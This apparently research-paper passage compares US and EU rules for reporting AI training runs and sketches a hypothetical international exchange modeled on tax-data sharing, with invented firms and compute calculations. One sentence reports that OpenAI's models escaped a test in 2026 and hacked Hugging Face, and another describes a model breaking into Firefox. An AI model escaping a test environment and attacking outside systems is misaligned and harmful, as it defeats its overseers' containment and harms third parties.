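The deadlines for resellers can also conflict with those for their suppliers. A reseller has 15 days to report after learning of a reportable run, but its American supplier must file within 30 days of the transaction. If the reseller learns of the run 40 days after the transaction, the supplier has already missed its deadline.

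A provider that failed to report could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. For the $144 million rental in the earlier example, the maximum would be $288 million. Individuals who broke the rules wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### Cost and privacy

BIS estimated that the whole proposal would cost companies between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many resellers the proposal would affect. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high figure is based on 1,837 companies, including every telecommunications reseller in the country, though BIS expected most of those resellers to be unaffected.

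In the high estimate, carrying out and updating the identity checks accounts for 84 percent of the cost. Handling reports from resellers and reports on training runs accounts for 9 percent. A rule that covered only large training runs would therefore avoid most of the expense. BIS estimated that one AI report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic if the provider has to ask a customer about four years of security incidents.

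Companies had already raised many of their concerns in 2021, when the Commerce Department asked for views on the identity checks and on restricting foreign customers linked to cyberattacks. The plan did not yet include the AI reports. Most who commented on costs expected them to be substantial. Some wanted to be sure that the checks would comply with the EU's data protection law, and others doubted that the checks would stop skilled attackers. BIS replied that privacy laws either did not protect the data it wanted or exempted it.

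An April 2024 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warned that the rules could raise new concerns abroad about privacy, dependence on American technology companies and the reach of American law. Exchanging reports would address some of these concerns. For example, the Canadian government might accept an American report on a Canadian company more readily if it received a copy.

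### The order behind the draft is gone

The draft was based on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, called for the identity checks. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for the AI reports and extended the checks to foreign resellers. Both relied on a law that gives the president wide powers over dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The 2021 order remains in force, and a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures under the cyber emergency, which Trump extended in March 2026. Commerce could therefore still complete the identity checks, but the order that called for the AI reports is no longer in force. Because the emergency is still in effect, a president could probably restore the reports with a new order, without Congress.

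There is no sign that Commerce has finished either part. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the whole draft as a proposal in March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three important actions for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but not the cloud rule. The statement covers only priorities, so the draft may never have been formally withdrawn.

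Commerce had drafted a second report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) covers American developers and the owners of large computing clusters. Companies would report every quarter if they carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*. Commerce expected this to apply to at most 15 companies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

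That draft sets a numerical threshold, but it would require developers to report on their own work. Companies would have 30 days to answer a questionnaire, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*. The questions covered who holds the model's weights, how they are protected and how the model performed in safety tests (Mayer Brown, 2024). Commerce seems not to have finished this rule either.

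### American rules in late 2026

The newest American rule concerns who may use rented chips. Chinese companies have been able to rent advanced American chips in countries such as Thailand, though they cannot buy them. Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model this way. Nobody has tested the accusation in a formal proceeding. A provider's report on the training run could have helped to settle it.

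In November BIS issued a rule intended to close this gap. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the Trump administration's term for AI. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

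The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must then report the transaction. Officials could use such a report to help count the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but not to find out what a Canadian customer was training there.

Data centre operators will nevertheless have to learn more about their customers. To know whether a licence is necessary, they must find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is based and how much compute the customer uses. These are two of the main items in a training-run report, so a duty to report them would add little work once operators have collected them.

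Commerce's authority to regulate remote access is less certain, because export law has traditionally covered goods that cross a border. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill that would explicitly give Commerce that authority. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the summer.

Two voluntary arrangements cover developers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice, but the system applies to finished models rather than to a provider's customers.

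Six companies, including Google, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Google is a large compute provider, but neither arrangement legally requires it to report who trains models on its chips.

American rules in this field have been short-lived. The Biden administration issued worldwide chip controls in January 2025, and in May Commerce announced that it would not enforce them, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A partner country would therefore have reason to want the United States to put a reporting duty in a statute before sending its own reports.

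### The European duty falls on the developer

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

That is a tenth of the level in the revoked American order. A run on 30,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier would pass it on the tenth day:

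10²⁵ FLOP / (30,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4) = about 833,000 seconds, or 9.6 days

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance, they usually know before training starts that they will cross it. The notification must contain the information that shows the threshold has been or will be met. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must still notify the Commission.

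The Act's introductory text counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data toward the total, along with the main training run. A developer that splits a run between two providers must therefore add the parts together. In the earlier example, each half, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed the European threshold anyway. The weakness is that the Commission relies on the developer's own calculation.

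European Commission guidelines from July 2025 let developers estimate training compute either from their hardware, using a formula much like the one given earlier, or from the size of the model and its training data. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent.

Developers must also keep technical documentation on the computing resources they used, the training time and the energy consumed. The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. The Act does not require a cloud provider to confirm any of it unless the provider is also the developer.

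These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. The proposal would not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the two-week deadline.

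Other jurisdictions also put the duty on the developer or on the company that offers the service. China's 2023 rules require companies to register public chatbots that could influence opinion, regardless of the compute used to train them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers above a compute threshold to submit their risk-management results to the government. California requires the largest developers above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

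### The reports side by side

| | US cloud draft, January 2024 | US developer draft, September 2024 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Apparently never completed | Apparently never completed | In force |
| Who reports | Compute provider, also for its foreign resellers | Developer or owner of a large cluster | Developer |
| Whose training | Foreign customers' | Its own | Its own, if it offers the model in the EU |
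| Trigger | Model that could help with cyberattacks; no number set | Run above 10²⁶ operations, under way or planned within six months | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in total |
| Timing | 15 days after the transaction or after learning of it | Every quarter | Two weeks after crossing the threshold or learning that it will |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Sharing with other governments | No provision | Confidential unless the president decides otherwise | Allowed under conditions |

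The American cloud draft and the European rules overlap in only a few items:

| Item | US cloud draft | EU notification and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | Yes, with its owners | Yes |
| Compute | Estimate by the provider | Estimate by the developer |
| Dates | Expected start and end | Training time, on request |
| Type of chip | Yes | Not expressly |
| Number of chips | No | Not expressly |
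| Location of the data centre | No | Not expressly |
| Company that supplied the compute | Yes | Not expressly |
| Name of the model | No | Yes |

### Permission to send a report abroad

Article 78 of the AI Act already allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU "where necessary", if they have an agreement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Otherwise, the article requires them to keep the information they receive confidential and to protect trade secrets.

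Once such an agreement existed, this would allow the Commission to answer a Canadian request about a particular developer. Whether it would also allow automatic exchange, in which the Commission would send every notification about a Canadian company on a fixed date, is less clear, because someone would have to argue that sending all the reports was necessary. The tax authorities' convention avoids this problem with a separate article for automatic exchange, and a training-run agreement would be safer with one too.

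Other governments could get some of the information without an exchange. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. Governments can learn from the list that a model has crossed the threshold, but not who supplied the chips.

American officials have no comparable clause. The cloud draft does not provide for sending reports to foreign governments, and a federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. The developer draft would have put its reports under the Defense Production Act, which protects confidential answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. A yearly exchange would need a general authorisation, because it could hardly depend on a presidential finding for each batch.

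### Filling one record from two reports

If the American cloud draft were in force, the two systems together could supply most of a basic record: the developer, the model, the provider, the amount of compute, the type of chip and the expected dates. The number of chips and their location would still be missing. Commerce could add both to its draft fairly easily, because providers already have the information.

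The two reports would be more useful for checking each other. If the Canadian developer notified the Commission of a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and an American provider reported a run of 6 × 10²⁵, officials who saw both reports could ask where the other half of the training took place. With a margin of 30 percent, the developer's true total could be anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.6 × 10²⁶, which could explain a small difference between the reports but not a missing half.

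The Commission currently has only the developer's figure, and the US government has no routine report from the provider to compare it with. Even if both systems were running, an American company that trained a model in its own data centres and kept it for internal use would probably appear in neither, because it would not be a foreign customer or offer the model in Europe.

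## A training-run exchange built from the tax rules, worked through

No government or research group seems to have published a plan that uses the CRS, or any other tax exchange, as a model for exchanging training-run reports. The exchange below is therefore only an illustration, with invented companies and round numbers.

The nearest published idea is a short passage by Heim and colleagues, who suggest that an American provider with a customer from an allied country could report to that country's government instead of the US government, if the two governments exchange some information. They propose this mainly to avoid privacy disputes like those in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. As under the CRS, the report would reach the customer's home country. But it would come straight from a foreign company, and the government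 best able to audit that company might see only part of the report.

### What others have proposed

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called for an international reporting regime for developers and compute providers, according to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). He argued that it would expose developers who split training between providers and across borders to avoid scrutiny. He suggested reporting only metadata where possible, such as the amount of computing rather than its content. He accepted that national security might require some exceptions.

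Other proposals would send the information to a new international body. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* describes a Global Compute Registry, run by a consortium open to all countries. Owners of large computing clusters would report where the clusters are, how powerful they are, who gets access and for what purpose. *OHGOOD* proposes a non-profit register of AI chips and their owners. It would show who could train a powerful model, but not who had trained one.

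*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a structure closer to the tax system's. Countries would require usage reports and audit data centres under their own laws, and an international agency would harmonise and monitor those laws, much as the Global Forum does for tax. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Each state would report every training run above 10²² FLOP to a central technical body before the run began. The report would include all the code and training data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that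 some models already exceeded in 2025. A tax exchange is far less intrusive, since a government only learns what somebody has done and nobody has a veto.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, draw on taxation, though not on the exchange of tax data. They compare limits on chip use with a tax code, customer checks with the tax employers withhold from wages, and reviews of computing logs with tax audits. Their aim is a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could stop large training runs.

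In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared this paper with seven other proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Five of the eight include reporting of compute usage, and two include checks by compute providers on who their customers are. Only *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, includes both. An exchange modeled on the tax rules would need both, because a foreign government can do little with a compute figure unless it knows whose compute it was.

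### The parts of the exchange

A training-run exchange would need the three things that the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* lists for the CRS: rules for collecting the data, a legal basis for sending them abroad, and a technical system to carry them. Each part of the tax system has a possible counterpart:

| Tax exchange | Training-run exchange |
|---|---|
| Reporting institution | Compute provider, including a company that supplies only its own developers; the parent reports for the whole group |
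| Reportable customer | Developer with its headquarters in another member country, if its training exceeds a reporting floor |
| Due diligence | Signed declaration of the customer's owner, home country and planned work, which the provider checks |
| Account record | Record with twelve fields |
| Competent authority | One office per member, such as the US Commerce Department or the European Commission's AI Office |
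| Convention and multilateral agreement | Treaty that permits automatic exchange, and an agreement between the authorities on fields, dates, security and permitted use |
| Common Transmission System | Encrypted files in a common format |
| Codes for new, corrected and deleted records | The same codes, plus one for forecasts |

*Due diligence.* A compute provider can check a customer's declaration against its own files, as a bank does, and also against what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues describe a way to do the second check, in which the provider would list the few chip configurations it sells that can train a frontier model, use technical data to learn what training looks like on each, and compare every large customer's workload with the customer's declaration.

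In one study they cite, software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice, and that researchers usually ran the test workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than a real data centre. If 400 customers a year crossed the reporting floor, software with that error rate would misclassify 20 of them, so the provider's staff would have to follow up doubtful cases. The staff could also ask every existing customer of this size for a declaration, since there would be so few.

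The national authority needs the power to make companies report. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, would oversee audits of developers above a compute threshold. Some institutes would need stronger powers to collect training-run reports. Britain's institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory mandate to do so, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

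In their agreement, the members would have to decide how to treat military and intelligence work. They could let a government withhold a record on security grounds but require it to publish how many it withheld each year. Partners could then easily spot a country that withheld most of its records and suspend the exchange with it, as tax authorities can when a partner exempts too many accounts.

*Transmission and correction.* For a few hundred records a year, the members would not need a system as large as the tax authorities' system. They could still copy its methods, and the OECD's *Common Reporting Standard* page already offers a generic status message that authorities could adapt. The extra code for forecasts would let a provider file an estimate when a run begins and replace it with the actual figures afterwards.

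### Who should receive a record

A bank customer's record goes to the country of residence, but a training run has no tax residence, so the members would have to choose a recipient:

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's home country | Can question the developer and add up its training in all member countries | May not want to restrain its own company |
| Country with the data centre | Can inspect the site | Does not see training elsewhere |
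| All members | Any of them can add up the runs and check on the others | Every member holds a copy that a thief could steal |

The home country should receive the full record, because it has the most power over the developer and needs only one copy to do its job. The home country would be the one where the managers of the developer's ultimate parent company work, because a test based on registration would be too easy to satisfy with a letterbox company. The country with the data centre would receive a copy of the records about the chips in its territory.

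Tax authorities want to find their residents' hidden money, but the Canadian government may be reluctant to question a successful Canadian AI company. To reduce this serious risk, the agreement could require Canada to send its calculated total for the run to every authority that had supplied a record. If the records came from three countries and one of the data centres was in a fourth, five governments would hold some of the information. On the earlier assumption that each holder has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach per year, the annual chance of at least one breach would be about 5 percent, compared with 33 percent if 40 members held everything.

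The other members would receive nothing automatically but could ask. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025) suggests similar tiers for AI safety institutes: information they should share by default, information they should assess case by case, and information that requires strong trust. It warns that careless sharing could leak capabilities or damage relations with the companies.

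Copying the CRS exactly would leave two gaps. A bank need not report customers from countries outside the exchange, so a developer from a non-member country could rent chips in five member countries without any authority seeing the total. The members could close this gap by naming one authority in advance to collect the records on each non-member country's developers. The CRS also leaves out customers who bank in their home country. Canada would therefore need its own law requiring its providers to report Canadian developers. Otherwise, the total for a Canadian developer's run could omit the part done in Canada.

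### A record with twelve fields

Suppose Tamarack, an invented developer in Montreal, rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia from Cascade Compute, an invented American provider. The record that the Commerce Department sends to Ottawa might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and status | US-2027-0031, final | Provider |
| Developer | Tamarack Inc., Montreal | Provider |
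| Ultimate parent and home country | Tamarack Holdings, Canada | Provider, from the customer's documents |
| Provider, and owner of the chips if different | Cascade Compute, Seattle | Provider |
| Data centre | Johor, Malaysia | Provider |
| Number and type of chips | 20,000 Nvidia H100 | Provider |
| First and last day | 1 March to 29 May 2027 | Provider |
| Estimated compute | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 40 percent of peak speed | Provider |
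| Type of work | Training a new model | Provider, by inference |
| Number format | 16-bit | Only the customer |
| Run number | Tamarack-3 | Only the customer |
| Compute from other providers for the same model | None | Only the customer |

Some of the provider's entries are more reliable than others. According to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of the information that identifies them, but they can hardly alter the billing data on chips and hours. They could disguise the patterns in network traffic and power use, though this would probably reduce performance. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code or data.

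Officials would need the last two fields in the table most if a developer divided a run between providers, and only the developer can fill them in. A provider could require the answers before it hands over the chips, but it could do little to check them. Chips such as the H100 have a protected mode that could eventually let a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

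### Estimating the compute

Cascade can calculate most of the estimate from its bill. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7,776,000 s = about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The number of chips and the time are exact. The speed is nearly exact, since Scher and colleagues give the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, about 1 percent less than 10¹⁵. The 40 percent is the least certain factor. At 30 percent of peak speed, the same rental would produce 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50 percent, 7.8 × 10²⁵. If the chips could run at full speed throughout, they would produce 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the bill alone is not enough to rule out a run above 10²⁶.

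A provider can get a better figure by measuring. Heim and colleagues list counters built into the chips, the flow of data to and from the chips' memory, and power consumption as possible sources of data. The members would also have to agree on one method of calculation, because even specialists' estimates can be imprecise. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues write that a developer would need about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed to reach 10²⁶. By the formula above, about 38,000 chips would be enough, and 60,000 would produce 1.6 × 10²⁶.

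The number format matters even more. Chips like the H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less precise, as with 16-bit ones. At the same 40 percent of peak speed, Tamarack's run would then come to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they would use the doubled figure. Any consistent rule would work for an exchange, but if Cascade assumed 16-bit numbers and Tamarack used 8-bit ones, the recorded total would be half the true one.

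### One model, three providers

For its next model, Tamarack uses providers in three countries, one after another. It does 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with Cascade in the United States, 4 × 10²⁵ with Hoshi Compute in Japan and 3 × 10²⁵ with Fjord Compute in Norway, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. Suppose the members have agreed that a home country should question any developer whose run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. None of the three providers handles more than half that amount.

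Existing rules would not reliably reveal the total. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to add up the parts, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no regime has an independent technical way to check such figures or to detect training distributed across reporting boundaries.

An exchange could reveal it, but only if the floor at which providers must report is much lower than the 10²⁶ that prompts questions. If the floor were also 10²⁶, Canada would receive nothing. With a floor of 3.5 × 10²⁵, Canada would receive the American and Japanese records, which add up to 9 × 10²⁵, and see no reason to act. It would receive all three records only if the floor were below 3 × 10²⁵.

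Heim and colleagues are less worried about splitting. They argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part below a threshold set just above today's models. This argument holds up well for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but Tamarack needs only two providers to keep each part of a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run below 10²⁶.

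A floor of 10²⁵ would force Tamarack to use more than ten providers for the same run. Koopmanschap and Barten list three proposals that leave an even wider margin, each setting one level for monitoring or licensing and another, a hundred times higher, for prohibition.

A lower floor also covers more customers. About 800 chips running all year at 40 percent of peak speed perform 10²⁵ operations. Only 80 chips are needed to reach 10²⁴, so a floor at that level would cover many start-ups and universities. Some of the customers above 10²⁵ would be serving finished models to the public. The floor should therefore apply only to training, even though the exchange would then depend on the provider's judgement of what the customer is doing.

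The members would need a second test for very short rentals. A developer could rent 32,000 chips for a week from each of thirteen providers in turn. Each provider would see less than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the total would reach 10²⁶. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend recording the speed of the rented chips as well as the total computation. The members could require providers to report any training on a cluster fast enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days, however briefly the customer uses it.

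### What has to match

Once the three records reach Ottawa, officials still have to recognise that they concern the same corporate group. The American record names Tamarack Inc., the Japanese one names Tamarack Japan, and the Norwegian one names Borealis Research, a subsidiary whose name doesn't show who owns it. All three records must therefore identify the same ultimate parent. Tax offices struggle to match company accounts because companies lack a common identification number, but there are so few large AI developers that the members could assign a number to each group.

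Officials must also establish that the three records concern one model. Tamarack might have trained three separate models of 5, 4 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case no run exceeded 10²⁶. If Tamarack gave all three providers the same run number, officials could easily tell that the records concerned one model, but a developer that wanted to avoid questions would give each provider a different number.

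The dates are a clue, since a run that stops in Japan on 30 June and continues in Norway on 2 July looks like one project. Tamarack would also have to move the half-trained model to Norway, and both providers would have a record of the transfer because they meter the data that enter and leave their clusters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, but a large customer moves that much data for many other reasons.

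The safest rule would be to treat all of a group's training within twelve months as one run unless the developer shows otherwise. This would produce false alarms, especially for companies that train many medium-sized models, but these would be tolerable if officials could use the records only to ask questions, as with multinationals' country reports. The twelve months should be a rolling period, because with calendar years a developer could start in October and have half its run counted in each year.

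### Counting the same chips twice

Canada could also arrive at a total that is too high. Suppose Fjord does not own the chips it rents to Borealis but resells capacity from Polar Data, a company in Iceland, and both report the run. Suppose also that Cascade filed a forecast of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before its final figure of 5 × 10²⁵. Ottawa would then have five records:

| Reported by | Customer named | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Should Canada count it? |
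|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, forecast | Tamarack Inc. | 6 | No, the final record replaces it |
| Cascade, final | Tamarack Inc. | 5 | Yes |
| Hoshi | Tamarack Japan | 4 | Yes |
| Fjord | Borealis Research | 3 | Yes |
| Polar Data | Borealis Research | 3 | No, these are the chips that Fjord resells |

An official who searched for "Tamarack Inc." and used the final record would find 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One who recognised the subsidiaries but added up every record would get 2.1 × 10²⁶. The correct total is 1.2 × 10²⁶.

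The forecast is easy to match to the final record if the final record quotes the forecast's reference number, as corrections do under the CRS. Duplicate reports from resellers are harder to handle. The members could require a report only from the company that signs the contract with the developer, but they would then depend on small resellers that may keep poor records. If the owner of the chips reports too, officials can find duplicates by comparing the data centre, the dates and the number of chips. The figures may not match exactly, because resellers bundle infrastructure from other providers, as Lawfare explains, so one of Fjord's records might cover chips with several owners.

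Joint projects would cause a different kind of double counting. If Tamarack trained the model with a French company, Canada and France would each receive every record at its full value, as two countries do for a joint bank account. Both would need the full figure to judge the run, but anyone who added the Canadian and French totals would count the run twice.

Tamarack's own notification to the European Commission should also stay out of the sum, since it describes the same computing from the developer's side.

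Officials who are unsure whether two records overlap should count both at first. Tamarack has every reason to correct a total that is too high when Ottawa asks about it, but Ottawa has no reason to ask about a total that is too low.

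## Where the comparison with tax fails

Better drafting could fix many weaknesses in the hypothetical exchange, such as a reporting floor that is too high. But the CRS relies on four conditions that drafting cannot reproduce for AI. A tax authority can still collect what it is owed after a delay, it raises revenue from the data it receives, it rarely competes with the people the data describe, and a euro is worth much the same from one year to the next.

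### A trained model cannot be taken back

If the French authority learns in 2028 that Claire Morel hid interest income in 2027, France loses little from the delay, because it can still charge her the tax, add interest and impose a penalty.

A trained model is a set of files. Once other people have copied them, no government can be sure of finding every copy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download. In an offline test environment, it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, though the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. A government that now considered the model too dangerous could use a training-run report to find out who made it, but could not withdraw it.

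Suppose a developer trains a model from 10 January to 10 April 2027. On the CRS calendar, its home country would receive the record by 30 September 2028, more than 17 months after the run ended. In October 2026, Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated how fast sales of AI chips are growing, measured by the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. If that pace continued, quarterly sales would almost quadruple between the end of the run and the exchange of the record:

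2^(17.7 / 9) = about 3.9

This figure covers only new chips, and growth may slow. Still, the developer would probably have trained a successor by then, so officials would be reading about an outdated model.

Harm can also come before a model's release. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's models escaped a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. So even a report filed promptly at the end of training might be too late.

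The best reply is to drop the annual calendar. Providers could report when a large run begins and again when it ends. Members could keep a yearly exchange for audits, comparing the year's records with bills and chip counts. If providers had 15 days to report, as in the American cloud draft, and reports were forwarded immediately, the home country would know about the January run by 25 January, with 75 days of training left.

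This deals with the delay, but the government also needs the power to stop a run or hold back a release. The CRS offers no model for such a power because tax authorities can usually wait. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare collecting back taxes with seizing illegal chips or fining a data centre after a violation. Back taxes with interest largely make up for the original loss. Seizing the chips could prevent another run, but neither measure would undo the run that broke the rules.

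### Who benefits when a government acts

A tax authority has an obvious reason to use the records it receives. Denmark collects more tax from its residents by using them, whether or not France does the same. Some tax offices were slow to start using their records, but none had to fear that taxing hidden wealth would mainly benefit foreigners.

A government that supervises its own AI developer is in a different position from a tax authority. If Canada questions Tamarack and delays the company's model for three months of safety tests, Canada bears most of the cost in lost business, while people everywhere benefit from the lower risk, including those in countries that do nothing.

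Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose Canada and France each have one large developer. Supervising a developer is a 4-point burden on its own government, and the added safety is worth 3 points to each country.

| | France supervises | France does not |
|---|---|---|
| Canada supervises | Canada 2, France 2 | Canada −1, France 3 |
| Canada does not | Canada 3, France −1 | Canada 0, France 0 |

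Canada is one point better off if it does not supervise, whatever France does. The same is true for France, so both may choose not to supervise and get 0 points each, although they would get 2 each if both supervised. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the values assigned. A government that feared a disaster at home might value its own safety at 5 points, and would then supervise its developer even if no other government did. Governments that see AI mainly as an industry to promote are more likely to be in the position shown in the table.

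Reciprocity is the strongest answer because the exchange would repeat. If Canada stopped supervising, it would gain one point in the first quarter, but if France then stopped too, Canada would lose two points in every later quarter. Most governments would think the later losses outweigh the initial gain.

OpenAI published internal measurements of its models' training progress on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own 12 days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the second release as a response in kind. This reciprocity is a hopeful sign, but each company chose what to publish and could stop at any time.

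Reciprocity also requires each side to notice when the other stops doing its part. Auditors could detect missing records by comparing the records they received with chip counts. It would be much harder to tell whether Canadian officials had questioned Tamarack seriously or accepted its first answer. If Canada had to send back its total for each run, as in the invented exchange, the total would show that officials had added up the figures, but not whether they had acted on them.

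The flow of records would also be uneven. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. If the United States joined, its providers would supply most of the records, but it would receive fewer because its developers would have less need to rent chips abroad. Tax havens also sent more records than they received, but they were mostly small, and larger countries could pressure them.

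### When the lawful recipient is a competitor

The CRS confidentiality rules protect records from theft and from misuse by officials. They are based on the assumption that a record does no harm if the recipient uses it properly. That is reasonable in tax, because a tax office does not compete with the taxpayers whose records it receives.

A government that lawfully receives a training-run report may be funding a rival model, or its armed forces may want to know how far another country has got. Its officials could read the report and, without leaking anything, advise their own ministers to spend more on chips. Access logs would not prevent this, because an official who had read the report for a permitted purpose could not forget it when giving advice.

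Even a little information about compute can reveal a lot. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in disclosing this.

Soon afterwards, Vladimir Nesov used the disclosure to revise his estimates for one group of Claude models, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He lowered his estimate of the parameters used for each piece of text from about 650 billion to 450 billion, and his estimate of the training hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. These guesses may be wrong, but he made them from little more than an upper limit. With a full training-run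 record, a rival could compare the exact compute with the model's public test results and estimate how efficient the developer's methods were.

The members could make the records less revealing by giving ranges instead of exact figures, but the home country needs exact figures to add up partial runs. Tamarack's three partial runs, of 5, 4 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would all fall in the range from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Canada would know only that the total was between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, so it could not tell whether the total exceeded 10²⁶. The home country therefore needs the exact figures immediately, while other members could receive ranges a year later, when the information would be less useful to a competitor.

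Allies could also start the exchange among themselves. They would still compete commercially, but they would have less reason to fear each other militarily. They could use the exchange to catch a developer that splits a run between allied countries, but not to find out what Chinese developers train in China.

The hypothetical exchange limits this risk by sending each full record to the developer's home country. If China joined, American authorities would send it records on Chinese companies, which the Chinese government could probably question anyway. But the American and Chinese governments would learn almost nothing about training runs that the other country's companies carry out at home. They are likely to worry about those runs most, and checking them would require something closer to arms control, with inspectors from both sides.

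### The same computation buys more each year

Inflation usually lowers the value of a euro by a few percent a year, while the value of a FLOP rises much faster than that because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much improvements in data and methods have raised training efficiency. They trained small models using the publicly known methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

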